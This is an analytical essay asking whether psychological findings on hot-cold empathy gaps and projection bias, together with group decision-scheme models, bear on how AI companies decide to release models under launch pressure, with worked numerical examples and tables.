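# Whether the psychology of hot states in individuals applies to companies' release decisions

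## The question and the argument behind it

Psychologists have found that calm people are bad at predicting what they will want and do when they are afraid, craving or in pain, and that people in those states are bad at predicting what they will want afterwards. This is called the hot-cold empathy gap. The evidence comes mostly from individuals choosing for themselves. People sometimes use it to argue that a company should set its safety rules well before a launch, because the judgment of those in charge will get worse as the date approaches. Whether that follows depends on how far a finding about individuals applies to a decision that many people make together, under procedures and with a lot of money at stake.

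Suppose an AI company has announced a new model for next week. It tested whether the model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and the result was ambiguous. Volunteers who used the model did somewhat better on harmless practice tasks than volunteers with only a search engine, but the groups were small and the difference may be luck. Yesterday a rival launched a comparable model. The company's release decision is whether to ship its model on the announced date, delay it, restrict it (to fewer customers, say) or cancel it.

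Several groups take part in a company's decision about whether to release a product. Testers can report a result, say how sure they are of it and ask for more time, but they rarely make the decision. Safety staff compare the result with any thresholds the company has written down and recommend for or against release. Product managers keep the schedule, know what a delay would cost and can propose a narrower launch. Executives decide, and often a single executive does. The board seldom votes on a launch, but it can demand the evidence and replace the chief executive.

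How much each of them can do varies by company. William Saunders worked at OpenAI for three years on teams preparing for AI systems smarter than people. He writes in *Principles for the AGI Race* that when the company drew up its first framework for dangerous capabilities, the chief executive was the main judge of whether a system was safe enough to deploy. A Safety Advisory Group gave advice but had no veto. In a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Holden Karnofsky quotes 2023 policies in which OpenAI promised to make its reports and decisions visible to its board, which could also ask for an outside audit, and Anthropic promised to share test results promptly with its governing bodies.

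### Hot states, cold states and the gap between them

A person is in a hot state when under the influence of a strong drive, emotion or pain, and in a cold state when free of it. In *Out of Control*, the economist George Loewenstein (1996) called these influences "visceral factors". A visceral factor is pleasant or unpleasant in itself, and it changes what a person wants at that moment. Hunger and fear, for example, are both unpleasant, and they make a person want to eat or to get away. He argued that visceral factors come and go with circumstances, while tastes change slowly, through experience and reflection.

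The effect of a hot state depends heavily on its strength. When the state is weak, people respond fairly sensibly, as when someone who is slightly sleepy goes home early. At moderate strength, they begin to struggle against their own impulses, for example by putting the alarm clock on the far side of the bedroom. When the state is strongest, they hardly make a decision at all; drivers who fall asleep at the wheel do not choose to.

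The empathy gap runs in both directions. Most demonstrations concern calm people who underestimate how a hot state would affect them. In *Changing Places*, a 2013 review of this research, Van Boven, Loewenstein and colleagues report fewer demonstrations of the reverse, in which someone who is hungry or frightened misjudges their later, calmer self. They suspect that this is because researchers focused on practical problems such as addiction. The gap also affects how people judge others. People tend to predict someone else's reaction by first asking how they would react themselves, so an error about oneself becomes an error about the other person. A calm board member is likely to misjudge the launch team much as she would misjudge herself in their place.

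Projection bias is a close relative, and a more general one, because it also covers slow changes such as getting used to a higher income. Loewenstein, O'Donoghue and Rabin, in *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility*, define it as predicting future tastes as if they lay closer to present tastes than they will. People usually get the direction of the change right and its size wrong. In their simplest model, $u(c,s)$ is the value of consuming $c$ in state $s$, and a person now in state $s'$ predicts that value as

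$$\tilde{u}(c,s \mid s') = (1-\alpha)\,u(c,s) + \alpha\,u(c,s').$$

The number $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and measures the bias. At 0 the prediction is correct, and at 1 the person expects to feel exactly as they do now. For example, a bottle of water might be worth 2 to a hiker at breakfast and 10 later on the mountain. If her $\alpha$ is one half, she predicts at breakfast that the bottle will be worth 6, so she packs too little water.

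### The argument in four premises

Spelled out, the case for deciding in advance goes like this:

1. People in a cold state misjudge what they will want and do in a hot state, and once they are in the hot state they choose worse.
2. The pressure before a launch puts the people who decide into a hot state.
3. The company's decision carries the same error as theirs.
4. A rule that the company wrote in calm, and then kept, would decide better.

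Experiments on hunger, pain, craving and embarrassment support the first premise for individuals, but that premise combines two claims, that people mispredict what they will want in a hot state and that their judgment is worse when they are in one. The hiker who packed too little water mispredicted her thirst, but she is not making a mistake when she wants to drink. Loewenstein says explicitly that it makes good sense to eat when hungry and to take painkillers when in pain; the trouble starts when a strong feeling drives people away from what they themselves regard as their interest. So if an executive said in March that she would delay over an ambiguous test, and in June she wants to ship, her forecast was wrong, but that doesn't show which of her two judgments was better.

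The research on hot states also does not show that people are in one during a launch week. "Launch pressure" refers loosely to several things that happen at once. A rival's launch may frighten people, but it also gives them new information. Customers may leave, and holding back may protect the public less now that a comparable model is on the market. Executives may own shares whose value depends on the release date. Even a calm person would respond to all of this, rightly or wrongly, and writing the release rule earlier would not weaken the financial incentives.

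The remaining factors, which could count as visceral, are fear, excitement, exhaustion, and the embarrassment of missing a date that everybody knows. Van Boven and colleagues include fear and embarrassment among the states that produce empathy gaps. Loewenstein gives examples from working life, including car salespeople who insist that the customer buy now and lawyers who save the damaging questions for a tired witness. His closest example to a launch is the labor dispute, in which negotiators commonly bargain round the clock as a strike deadline approaches, although these last sessions seldom bring out new information. He guesses that both sides know people concede more readily when the reward is sleep. But a negotiator at four in the morning is probably in a much more intense state than a product manager on a Wednesday afternoon a week before launch, and people manage well enough when such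 states are mild.

Hot states can also make people cautious, though the argument tends to rest on the assumption that they make people reckless. On Loewenstein's account, fear makes withdrawal attractive, but its effect on a release depends on what the person fears. An executive who fears a rival wants to ship, while a tester who fears having helped a terrorist wants to stop. Both are in a hot state, so a theory of hot states alone cannot predict which of them the company will follow.

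### From the members to the company

That last point is part of premise 3, which needs its own evidence even if everyone at the company is in a hot state. An organization can inherit, dampen or amplify a bias of its members. Each term compares the organization's bias with that of its members when they decide alone.

Suppose that a typical member, shown evidence as ambiguous as this, would ship 40% of the time when calm and 55% of the time in the week before a launch, although nothing relevant to the merits has changed. That 15-point difference is the bias. A company whose own rate also rises by 15 points inherits the bias, one whose rate rises by 5 dampens it, and one whose rate rises by 30 amplifies it. The comparison depends on the change in the rate rather than its level, so a company can be more cautious than its members in quiet months and still amplify their bias in a launch week. A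 company that ships 90% of the time every week may be reckless, but it has no hot-state bias.

How much members' biases affect a company's decision depends heavily on the decision rule, which is how their views are combined into one decision. If a single executive decides and ignores advice, the decision fully reflects that executive's bias, even if everyone else is calm. If the head of safety has a veto, a calm one can stop a launch that excited colleagues want, and a frightened one can stop a launch that should have gone ahead. Under majority voting, the outcome depends on how many members lean each way at the start.

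Members of a company may also be in different states. The testers may be exhausted while the board knows about the launch only from a memo. Loewenstein thinks such distance can help, and remarks that few of the classic tragedies would have happened if the protagonists had handed their decisions to a disinterested party. But he adds that people deciding for others tend to give too little weight to what those others are feeling. A distant board may therefore be calmer than the launch team but worse at seeing how strained the team has become. People who work in the same building toward the same date can also frighten or excite each other. A study of how one person responds to a plate of food cannot show any of this.

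### What if-then commitments are for

Premise 4 is about the remedy, and the standard one among AI developers is the if-then commitment. This is a promise to take a stated safety measure if a stated capability or risk appears, and to delay the product if the measure is not ready. Karnofsky, who helped to develop the idea in 2023, works through one example in detail. The "if" is a model that could advise a malicious amateur well enough to give him a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. His notes describe someone with a college education, no relevant expertise, and perhaps $50,000 and six months, and they put a substantial chance at more than 10 percent. The "then" is that the company may offer the model only in ways that reliably keep such a person from getting the advice, and must store it where terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. A developer that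 cannot do this should not deploy the model or even keep it.

It would be natural to expect distorted judgment among his reasons for committing early, and it is not there. The reasons he does give are these:

- The commitment is a compromise between people who expect the dangerous capability soon and people who expect it late or never, because the second group thinks it will cost them little beyond testing.
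- It gives the people who design tests a clear target.
- Companies find out by trial what works, which prepares the ground for industry standards and regulation.
- It helps a company plan and hire for protections that take long to build, and it may start a "race to the top" in which developers compete on safety.

All of these would hold even for a company whose staff always stayed calm. He comes closest to discussing the quality of judgment in a passage on enforcement, where he asks how to ensure that companies interpret test results reasonably. His answer is more scrutiny from the board, the wider staff and outside auditors. This guards against bad practice going unnoticed, whatever its cause. His main worry about voluntary promises is also commercial. He does not expect them to stop companies from racing toward large opportunities, and he would regulate developers more strictly than they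 would regulate themselves.

If-then commitments might still protect against hot states, even if their designer never mentioned that purpose. The ambiguous test is a good case to check. Karnofsky explains that most tests use an easier task than the one people fear, so a poor score is reassuring, but a good score leaves open whether the model has the dangerous capability. Commitments can therefore include a buffer, which triggers the safety measures once tests suggest that the capability is near. In the example, a well-drafted buffer would settle the decision before anyone became nervous. With a vague buffer, the same people would still have to make a judgment in the same week, but about whether the capability is near instead of whether to ship.

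Escape clauses raise a similar difficulty. Karnofsky accepts that early commitments may lapse if a competitor that keeps no such commitments is close to building more capable models. Someone has to judge whether a competitor is that close, and will most likely do so just after a rival's launch.

Rules written in a calm state can also be flawed. Loewenstein points out that two of his propositions have opposite implications for how strict such rules will be. Because future discomfort feels unreal, people readily impose it on themselves, which favors strict rules. But because they also underestimate how much the discomfort will affect their behavior, they see little need for rules. A calm board might adopt severe rules it has not thought through, or might trust itself and adopt none. And a company that drafts its policy in the week after an accident is hardly in a cold state.

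### Bad judgment without a hot state

Saunders makes a claim about distorted judgment that is easy to confuse with the argument above. He writes that people who have spent much of their working lives on a system, including its safety, "can't be trusted to really think critically" about what might go wrong with it, and he thinks this would be hard for anyone. His claim is plausible, but it is an insider's observation and he offers no experiments. It also differs from the argument about hot states because the cause he names is investment in the system, which is as strong six months before the launch as on the night before. If he is right, a rule that the builders write early will also reflect their bias.

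So his remedy is mainly to change who is involved in the decision. At a minimum, he wants someone without a conflict of interest to take part in a high-risk decision, and he wants independent parties to review the case for going ahead. He also thinks a developer in a race should write down in advance the conditions under which it would stop. His general reason for having principles is that they may guide him when he is biased, swayed by the people around him, misinformed or manipulated. That is closer to the hot-state argument than anything in Karnofsky's paper, although the list does not include a passing state of fear or excitement.

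One episode he recounts shows how much people at a company can disagree before any launch. The first draft of OpenAI's framework did not say whether the company would release a system it knew to be at "Critical", the most severe risk level. A senior executive asked, in effect, whether one couldn't imagine wanting to deploy such a system. Saunders and several colleagues argued that OpenAI should promise not to release systems at the two highest levels unless it could reduce the risk, and OpenAI made that promise. The executive expressed the wish to keep the option open in a very cold setting, a discussion of policy for future systems.

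## What the individual studies show, and whether launch pressure resembles them

No launch was in sight when the executive in Saunders's story wanted to keep open the option of releasing a dangerous system. We don't know whether the same person would have argued harder for it during a launch week. The relevant experiments studied hungry, thirsty, craving or embarrassed people making small choices about things like a snack or a five-dollar dare. Their details show what kind of pressure leads to a bad forecast and when a changed mind counts as a mistake.

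### How a strong feeling changes a choice

Loewenstein argued in 1996 that strong feelings narrow a person's attention. A hungry person thinks about food and values other things less. She also becomes impatient about food, and would rather have a little now than more tomorrow. Strong feelings turn people inward too, so someone in pain or afraid thinks less about others. This last effect would matter a great deal for a release, because the people a dangerous model could hurt are mostly outside the company.

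He expected the impatience to have limits, however. Hunger should make people impatient about food but not affect their choices about money, as long as the money can't buy food. If so, an exhausted product manager would make worse decisions about sleep than about test results. A later experiment suggests that the limit is not so strict. The Psychonomic Society's *You are not yourself when you're hungry* describes how participants made choices such as five chocolate bars now or ten in four hours, in one session after fasting for 10 hours and in another shortly after eating. Hunger made them more impatient about food, and roughly a quarter of the effect carried over to things they could not eat. So a hot state may well affect unrelated decisions, but much less than it affects decisions about whatever would relieve it.

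Shipping can itself relieve a team's exhaustion and its fear of missing the date, while a delay means more weeks of the same work. If Loewenstein is right, the team will tend to overvalue shipping, even if hunger or tiredness doesn't affect its judgment of other matters.

Loewenstein put his account into seven propositions and called them tentative. Some of his best evidence came from a 1984 study in which Christensen-Szalanski asked pregnant women whether they wanted anesthesia during childbirth. A majority said no, but most of them changed their minds once they were in labor and in pain. None changed their minds shortly before labor, though some should have if they had merely become more impatient as the day approached. Women who had given birth before also changed their minds, so having been through the pain did not help them much in predicting their reaction to it.

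He explains this by the way people remember feelings. They can recall that something hurt and where they were at the time, but they can't call up the pain itself as they might a face or a tune. When the psychologist Stephen Morley asked people about a past pain, 41% could recall nothing of the sensation, and nobody felt it again. But about half of the childbirth studies that Loewenstein cites found that women remembered the pain accurately or even exaggerated it, while the other half found that they underestimated it. So it is unclear how much an executive's experience of earlier launches would help her predict the next one.

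### Choosing next week's snack

The most useful numbers come from *Predicting Hunger* (Read and van Leeuwen, 1998), a study of 200 employees at banks, insurance companies, a hospital, a university and some shops in Amsterdam. Each person chose a free snack that the researchers would bring in exactly one week. Some chose right after lunch, and others chose late in the afternoon, when most people are hungry. The researchers also told them whether the snack would come after lunch or late in the afternoon. The healthy options were apples and bananas, and the unhealthy ones were chocolate bars, crisps and nuts.

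Someone who will be full when the snack arrives has no reason to take today's hunger into account. People did so anyway, as the share who chose an unhealthy snack shows:

| | Hungry at delivery | Full at delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry when choosing | 78% | 44% |
| Full when choosing | 56% | 26% |

Being hungry when choosing raised the share by 22 percentage points in the first column and 18 in the second. Future hunger raised it by more, 34 and 30 points. People considered how they would feel in a week, but they adjusted too little. If the shares stand in for utility, $\alpha$, the measure of projection bias, is the fraction of the total effect that comes from the present state. Averaging the two columns gives a rough estimate of 20/52, or a little under 0.4.

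One week later the researchers came back and let people choose again, saying that they did not know what anyone had picked the first time and that everyone could have any snack they liked. The unhealthy share rose from about half to more than four fifths. Read and van Leeuwen argue that this rise reflects something other than the empathy gap. The employees who chose after lunch for delivery after lunch could tell how full they would be, because they were just as full when they chose. Yet the share of them who took an unhealthy snack rose from 26% to about 70%.

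The researchers attribute this to a preference for immediate pleasure. In the model they use, a person values a stream of benefits $u_0, u_1, u_2, \ldots$ as

$$U = u_0 + \beta \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta^t u_t.$$

Here $\delta$ is ordinary discounting of the future, and $\beta$ reduces the value of everything that does not happen immediately when it is below 1. In the example, the healthy choice, an apple, brings a benefit of 25 at first and 200 later, the unhealthy one, chocolate, brings 100 both times, $\beta$ is one half and $\delta$ is 1. If the person is about to eat, the apple is worth $25 + 0.5 \times 200 = 125$ and the chocolate $100 + 0.5 \times 100 = 150$. If she chooses one period ahead, $\beta$ applies to both benefits, and the values are 112.5 and 100. So she plans to eat the apple but takes the chocolate when the time comes, even though her hunger has not changed.

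A company could behave in the same way. In March it plans to delay a release if a test is ambiguous. In June it ships anyway, because the revenue is now immediate and the harm is still distant, even if everyone involved is calm. A binding rule would help against this too, so better decisions at companies with early rules would not by themselves show that hot states had been the problem. Read and van Leeuwen make a similar point about Ulysses, a common example in discussions of self-control. He had his crew tie him to the mast before they reached the Sirens because he knew that his wishes would change, which means he had no empathy gap.

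The researchers used the time of day as a proxy for hunger, so tiredness in the late afternoon may have contributed to the results. The stakes were also tiny, and there was no penalty for breaking the plan. About 70% of those who had planned to eat fruit dropped the plan on the day. Even so, final choices differed somewhat according to what people had picked the week before. After seeing this result, the researchers suggested that people partly anchor on their earlier decision. A written but unenforced release policy might have a similar, modest effect on a company's decision.

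### Craving and stage fright

Cigarette craving is a stronger state than mild hunger. In *Exploring the Cold-to-Hot Empathy Gap in Smokers*, Sayette, Loewenstein and colleagues (2008) assigned 98 smokers to three groups. One group, while craving a cigarette, predicted how they would feel about smoking in a second session, when they would crave one again. Another group made the same prediction without a craving, and the third served as a comparison. The smokers who predicted without a craving, unlike those who were craving, underestimated how much they would value smoking in the second session.

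People in a hot state misjudge time. In *Effects of Smoking Urge on Temporal Cognition*, Sayette, Loewenstein and colleagues (2005) found that 45 seconds seemed to pass more slowly for smokers with a strong urge than for those with a weak one. Smokers at the peak of a craving also expect it to keep getting worse if they can't smoke, whereas cravings usually fade on their own. If fear before a launch works similarly, an executive would overestimate how long the embarrassment of a delay will last when her fear peaks. This is a guess, but a company could check it by asking her then and again a month later.

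Embarrassment is more relevant to office life than craving is. Van Boven and colleagues describe an experiment in which some participants could earn $5 by dancing to Rick James's "Super Freak" in front of a large audience. Others in the same room only imagined having that choice. Of those who imagined it, 31% thought they would dance, but only 8% of those who really had the choice agreed to dance. On average, people said they would need at least $21 to dance when the choice was imaginary and $53 when it was real.

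Here the hot state made people less willing to act. Other experiments on risk found effects in both directions. Van Boven and colleagues cite a study in which people took less risk with real money than with imaginary money, which suggests that people become more careful when something is at stake. *The dissolution of temporal distance increases risk-taking* (2018) reports that people took more risk as the event approached.

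### A worked example

Projection bias makes it possible to show how a sensible calm plan can fail. Take the company from the opening section, with its ambiguous test, and suppose that the extra safety from a delay is worth 7. The cost of the delay feels like 2 to people who are calm and like 10 to people under pressure. The staff who draft the policy are calm, and their $\alpha$ is 0.5. By the formula given earlier, they predict a cost of

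$$0.5 \times 10 + 0.5 \times 2 = 6.$$

The drafters expect the company to delay because the loss they predict, 6, is less than 7. When the week comes, the loss feels like 10, so the company ships. The drafters foresaw that a delay would hurt more under pressure, but even their prediction of three times the loss they felt themselves was too low. They are likely to think a statement of intent is enough, because they predict that nobody will want to break it.

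The drafters foresee the problem only if their bias is small enough. With these numbers, they predict a cost of $10 - 8\alpha$, which exceeds 7 when their bias $\alpha$ is below 0.375. They would then expect the company to ship, and could add a veto or an outside reviewer if they wanted to prevent it.

The example keeps the value of the delay fixed, which may be wrong. *fMRI evidence of a hot-cold empathy gap* (2013) concerns people who can pay to avoid eating something unpleasant. People who only imagine this choice may underestimate both the disgust and the pain of parting with money. If they underestimate the disgust more, they will actually pay more than they said they would. Likewise, fear of causing harm may grow before a launch along with the fear of missing the date. If the delay came to feel worth 11 instead of 7, the same company would delay, as it had forecast, even though it had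 underestimated both fears.

### When a change of mind is an error

Whether shipping was a mistake in the example depends on whether the true cost of the delay is closer to 2 or to 10. The company's behavior doesn't show which, because it looks the same in both cases. If the cost is 10, because important customers really would leave, shipping was right, and a rule that forced the company to delay would have made it worse off by 3. If the cost is 2, the company should have delayed, and shipping lost it 5.

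Launch pressure can reveal real problems that a delay would cause. An executive may learn only in June, after speaking to a hospital, that it needs the new model by July. People who felt calm in March may have felt that way because they hadn't thought about such problems, so their calm alone seems a poor reason to prefer their judgment.

The experiments suggest three tests for telling a hot-state error from a reasonable change of mind.

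**The choice changes with a state that is irrelevant to its merits.** An employee who picks chocolate for next week because she is hungry today meets this criterion if she will be full when it arrives. Someone who picks chocolate to eat while hungry does not, and neither does a woman in labor who asks for anesthesia, since anesthesia is meant to relieve pain. Before a launch, the team's exhaustion has no bearing on whether the model can help an amateur make a weapon, but a rival's launch might well be relevant to whether to ship.

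**Earlier forecasts missed the change.** The people who imagined dancing did not foresee how reluctant they would be. A board that wrote into its policy that it expected to reconsider if a rival launched first would have foreseen its change, as Ulysses did. The policy might still be a bad one, but the launch week would not have surprised the board. This test needs a written forecast, because people who are asked afterwards tend to remember having expected what happened.

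**Judgment reverts when the state passes.** If the executive still thinks in August that shipping was right, given what she knew in June, that counts against a hot-state error. If she is now appalled, that counts in favor, though her later judgment can also be mistaken. Loewenstein thinks people forget how strongly a past feeling moved them, so their own behavior later puzzles them. He cites Irena Scherbakowa, who interviewed hundreds of victims of Stalin's terror. Some had confessed to invented crimes or betrayed friends after long periods without sleep. Years later they judged themselves too harshly and were haunted by the memory, perhaps because they could no longer understand why such apparently mild methods had broken them. An executive looking back in August may likewise underestimate how tired she was, and she also knows by then whether anything went wrong.

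A case should pass all three tests, because it can easily pass any one of them for some other reason. News can make a forecast wrong, and a bad outcome can change someone's mind about a decision that was reasonable at the time. Even if a case passes all three, the effect of the hot state still has to be separated from the effects of whatever accompanies it. Read and van Leeuwen varied hunger and imminence independently, so they could separate the two effects. In a launch week, exhaustion, fear, new information and the prospect of immediate revenue all arrive together. To help separate them, reviewers could rate the same fictional test result in a quiet month and again in a launch week. The fictional result has no customers and no rivals, so if their ratings become more lenient, strain is a more plausible cause than news.

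### How a launch compares with the states in the experiments

The table compares the experimental states with two kinds of launch pressure. The launch entries are estimates because the experiments did not include launches.

| State | Bodily intensity | Duration | Who feels it | Relevant information in it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunger while choosing next week's snack | Low | Hours | The person who chooses | None, if she will be full at delivery |
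| Craving a cigarette | High | Minutes to hours | The person who chooses | Little about whether smoking is wise |
| Facing an audience | Moderate to high | Minutes | The person who chooses | Some, as the audience really will judge |
| Fear at a launch deadline | Low to high | Hours to days | Some of the staff, to different degrees | Some, if a real event caused it |
| Strain of long competition | Mostly low | Months or years | Much of the company | A good deal about rivals and costs |

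People may fail to predict a hot state even when it is mild. Read and van Leeuwen describe an experiment by Loewenstein and colleagues in which people could have either a chocolate bar or the answers to a general knowledge quiz. Those who chose before trying the quiz were much more likely to take the chocolate than those who had tried it and become curious. Curiosity about a quiz hardly involves the body, and people still failed to predict it. Mild launch pressure could therefore be enough to make a forecast wrong. Loewenstein ties loss of control to intense states, however, so a mildly nervous executive who changes her mind may still be weighing the options sensibly.

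Duration matters more. Fear at a deadline fits the experiments fairly well. It builds over hours or days, peaks, and goes away once the decision is made. People can write rules in the calmer period before it and look back in the calmer period after. If a company decides at two in the morning, after a bad result and with the announcement scheduled for nine, the research on hot states is clearly relevant.

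Competitive strain can last for years, and then there may be no cold state in which to write the rule. Suppose that in the worked example the cost of a delay feels like 10 in March as well as in June. The drafters' present state then matches their future one, so there is no empathy gap. Whatever their $\alpha$, they correctly predict a cost of 10 and write a rule that lets the company ship. If the strain distorts their judgment, it will distort the rule too, and writing the rule a few months earlier will not help. Somebody outside the competition might write a better one.

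It also matters who feels the pressure. The hungry employee, the smoker and the dancer all decided for themselves and bore the consequences. In a launch, the people under the most strain may not be the ones who decide, and most of the people a bad decision would harm feel none of this pressure because they have never heard of the model.

### When one person writes the rule and another applies it

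Writing a release rule most resembles the experiments in which people predict someone else's behavior. A policy team or a board may write the rule in a quiet month, and an executive may have to apply it a year later under pressure. The drafters must therefore predict what another person will do in a state they are not in. Loewenstein has applied the same idea to medicine, where doctors and nurses who are not in pain may undertreat their patients' pain.

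Van Boven and colleagues describe two studies of ownership in which experimenters gave some people a coffee mug and asked for their lowest selling price. Others stated the most they would pay for one. Owners wanted $5.78 on average, and buyers offered $1.69. Each side also guessed the other's price, and both guesses leaned toward the guesser's own. Buyers thought owners would ask for $4.18, and owners thought buyers would pay $3.30. The usual explanation is that owners dread losing the mug and buyers find it hard to imagine that dread.

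A later experiment with 76 students makes it less likely that the buyers erred only because they knew too little about owners, with emotion playing no part. It used either a chocolate bar, which people tend to have feelings about, or a highlighter pen. Owners asked for $2.52 for the chocolate and $1.66 for the pen, while buyers guessed they would ask $1.11 and $1.10. Buyers did not expect owners to be any more attached to the chocolate than to the pen, and their error was much larger for the chocolate. A team that has spent a year building a model is likely to be more attached to it than anyone is to a chocolate bar, and a drafter who has never built one may not allow for this. This attachment outlasts the deadline, so it fits Saunders's worry about people who are invested in a system at least as well as it fits a theory of passing hot states.

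Thirst produces a similar error. Van Boven and Loewenstein asked people at a gym to imagine three hikers lost without food or water. Before exercising, 57% thought the hikers would suffer more from thirst than from hunger. After exercising, when they were thirsty themselves, 88% thought so. O'Brien and Ellsworth later found the same pattern with cold, which gives the finding some independent support. People read about a lost hiker while either indoors or outside in a Michigan winter. Those outdoors were more likely to think the cold would bother the hiker most, but only if the hiker shared their politics.

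If a company's safety staff and product staff regard each other as different kinds of people, their own calm may have little influence on what they predict about each other. Their predictions could still be wrong for other reasons, for example if each side relies on an unflattering stereotype of the other.

Being in the same situation as other people also does little to help someone predict their behavior. In the dancing experiment, people who only imagined the choice predicted that 36% of others would dance for $5, and that a typical person would do it for $13. People who really faced the choice predicted 31% and $19. The true figures were 8% and $53. So even people who felt the embarrassment at that moment greatly overestimated how willing others would be to dance. Van Boven and colleagues explain this by a general belief people have that others care less about embarrassment than they do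 themselves.

A drafter could easily make this mistake about testers. Suppose the policy allows any tester to halt a launch by objecting at the final meeting. This safeguard is weaker than it looks, because a junior employee has to stand up and tell people who have worked on the product for a year that she isn't sure about a result. The drafter probably overestimates how many testers would do it, and may do so even after sitting silently through such a meeting.

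Experience can also create a gap. In another experiment that Van Boven and colleagues describe, participants who copied out a mildly funny joke five times found it less funny than those who copied it once, and they also thought it would be less funny to people hearing it for the first time. Repeated exposure to shocking pictures and annoying noises had similar effects. An executive who has been through ten launches may be used to alarming test reports and too quick to dismiss the reaction of someone reading her first. But the executive may also be right that the problems in such reports usually turn out to be harmless.

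Loewenstein describes work from the early 1990s by Ron Gold, who studied sexual behavior and AIDS among gay men. Gold suspected that information campaigns failed because men read them in a calm state and could not remember what they had been thinking in the heat of the moment. He asked one group to recall an occasion when they had had unprotected sex, pick from a list the excuses they had made to themselves, and say how reasonable these seemed now. Afterwards, 17% of this group had unprotected sex at least twice, compared with 41% of men who saw educational posters and 42% of a control group. The men were predicting and correcting their own behavior, so the method may not work when people try to predict and correct others. But a board revising its release policy could try something similar by asking those who decided on the last launch what they told themselves that week.

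## How a decision rule changes the bias of a committee's members

Even if we knew exactly how far launch pressure shifts each person's judgment, we would still need to know how the company turns their opinions into a decision. We can work out much of that step with simple probability.

Kerr, MacCoun and Kramer (1996), in *Bias in Judgment*, asked whether groups are more biased than individuals. They found fewer than 30 studies that compared the two directly, and the results conflicted. So they analyzed the question theoretically, using a model that the psychologist James Davis had published in 1973.

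### From opinions to a decision

People can be biased in several ways, and the kind that fits launch pressure is reacting to something that ought to make no difference, as when jurors treat an unattractive defendant more harshly. To measure it, compare two conditions that differ only in that respect. Let $p_L$ be the chance that a committee member, deciding alone, would approve a certain release in a quiet month, and $p_H$ the chance that she would approve it in a launch week on the same evidence. Her bias is $b = p_H - p_L$. The committee has its own chances of approving, $P_L$ and $P_H$, and its bias is $B = P_H - P_L$. The relative bias is

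$$RB = B - b.$$

A committee is more biased than its members when its $RB$ is positive, less biased when it is negative, and equally biased when it is zero.

Getting from $p$ to $P$ takes two steps. Suppose that the committee has eleven members. Before they discuss anything, anywhere from none to all eleven of them may favor the release, which makes twelve possible opening splits. If each member forms an opinion independently, the chance that exactly $k$ of them favor it is given by the binomial distribution:

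$$\pi_k = \binom{11}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{11-k}.$$

When $p$ is 0.30, the most likely split is three in favor and eight against, with a chance of about 26%.

The next step needs a social decision scheme, which is a table giving the probability of each group decision for each opening split. If $d_k$ is the chance that a committee with $k$ members in favor ends up approving, then the committee's overall chance of approving is

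$$P = \sum_{k=0}^{11} \pi_k d_k.$$

Kerr and colleagues write this as $P = \pi D$, where $\pi$ lists the chances of all the splits and $D$ is the table.

The table describes how the committee decides in practice, which may differ from its official rule. It reflects everything that happens between the initial split and the decision, including who talks most, who gives in and which facts never come up. A safety committee that officially works by consensus may in practice do whatever six of its eleven members wanted before the discussion.

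### Four social decision schemes

Kerr and colleagues examined four schemes. In the proportional scheme, a faction's chance of winning equals its share of the members, so four of eleven win 36% of the time. A committee would behave like this if it picked a member at random and did what she wanted. No study had found a group that works this way, but the scheme is a useful baseline because it makes $P$ equal to $p$, so the committee is always as biased as its members.

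In the majority scheme, whichever side starts with more members wins. This scheme or a similar one has the most evidence, especially for questions with no agreed way to show who is right. The ambiguous test from the opening section seems to raise such a question, since nobody can prove to a colleague that the result is or isn't a reason to wait.

In the equal-probability scheme, every option with at least one supporter is equally likely to win, so a lone dissenter's choice has the same chance as the one the other ten members support. Kerr and colleagues think groups may behave like this when members care little about the question or a great deal about staying on good terms. The evidence comes from a few rather unusual tasks.

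Asymmetric schemes favor one of the options. In a group solving a mathematics problem, one person with the right answer can often convince everybody else, because they all accept the rules she uses to prove it. The group favors the answer that fits its members' shared standard, and that standard can be wrong. The paper's example is Galileo's inquisitors, who took it as settled that everything revolves around the earth. The law intends criminal juries to favor acquittal, and juries that start out evenly split acquit about four times as often as they convict.

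In a company, the asymmetry could favor either caution or release. If everyone agrees that a model must be shown to be safe, a few doubters can stop a release by pointing out that nobody has shown it. If everyone agrees that the company ships unless somebody proves a danger, a few enthusiasts can win over a committee that mostly wanted to wait.

### The same pressure under different schemes

Suppose a release is unsafe, and pressure raises each member's chance of approving it from 30% to 45%. A committee of eleven that decides by simple majority approves the release if at least six members are in favor. In the quiet month, the chance of exactly six votes in favor is 5.7%, of seven 1.7% and of eight or more 0.4%, for a total of about 8%. In the launch week, the total is 37%. The members' chance rose by 15 percentage points and the committee's by 29, so the committee amplifies the bias, and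 $RB$ is about 14 points.

Now suppose the danger is more obvious, and the same pressure raises each member's chance from 5% to 20%. The committee's chance rises from almost nothing to about 1%, so in this case the decision rule almost removes a bias of the same size.

Majority rule favors whichever option is already more popular, and does so more strongly in larger groups. Kerr and colleagues compare this to the 1992 American presidential election, in which Clinton's 6-point lead over Bush among voters became a 37-point lead in the electoral college. When nearly all members oppose a release, a 15-point shift toward approval still leaves most of them against it, so the committee's decision rarely changes. When opinion is closer to even, the same shift often changes which side has the majority. In an eleven-member committee, majority rule enlarges a small shift when each member's chance of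 voting to approve is between about 29% and 71%, and at 50% it enlarges the shift 2.7-fold. A three-member committee is less sensitive. In the example where each member's chance rises from 30% to 45%, the committee's chance of approving rises from 22% to 43%.

So majority voting offers the least protection against pressure when the evidence is ambiguous. A committee needs little protection when a model has plainly failed its tests. Kerr, Niedermeier and Kaplan (1999), in *Bias in Jurors vs Bias in Juries*, later found the predicted pattern in an experiment on prejudicial publicity. Juries were more biased than individual jurors in a moderate case and less biased in an extreme one.

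The table also gives the results for the other schemes. The asymmetric results use the strongly asymmetric scheme that Kerr and colleagues built for eleven people. Under that scheme, the disfavored option nearly always wins if ten members support it, but wins only 23% of the time with nine supporters and 8% with six.

| How the decision is made | Member's chance of approving rises from 30% to 45% | Member's chance of approving rises from 5% to 20% |
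|---|---|---|
| One executive, or the proportional scheme | 30% to 45% | 5% to 20% |
| Simple majority of eleven | 8% to 37% | 0% to 1% |
| Equal probability, eleven members | 49% to 50% | 22% to 46% |
| Asymmetric, in favor of waiting | 3% to 6% | 1% to 2% |
| Asymmetric, in favor of release | 77% to 90% | 8% to 57% |
| Three sign-offs, all required | 3% to 9% | 0% to 1% |

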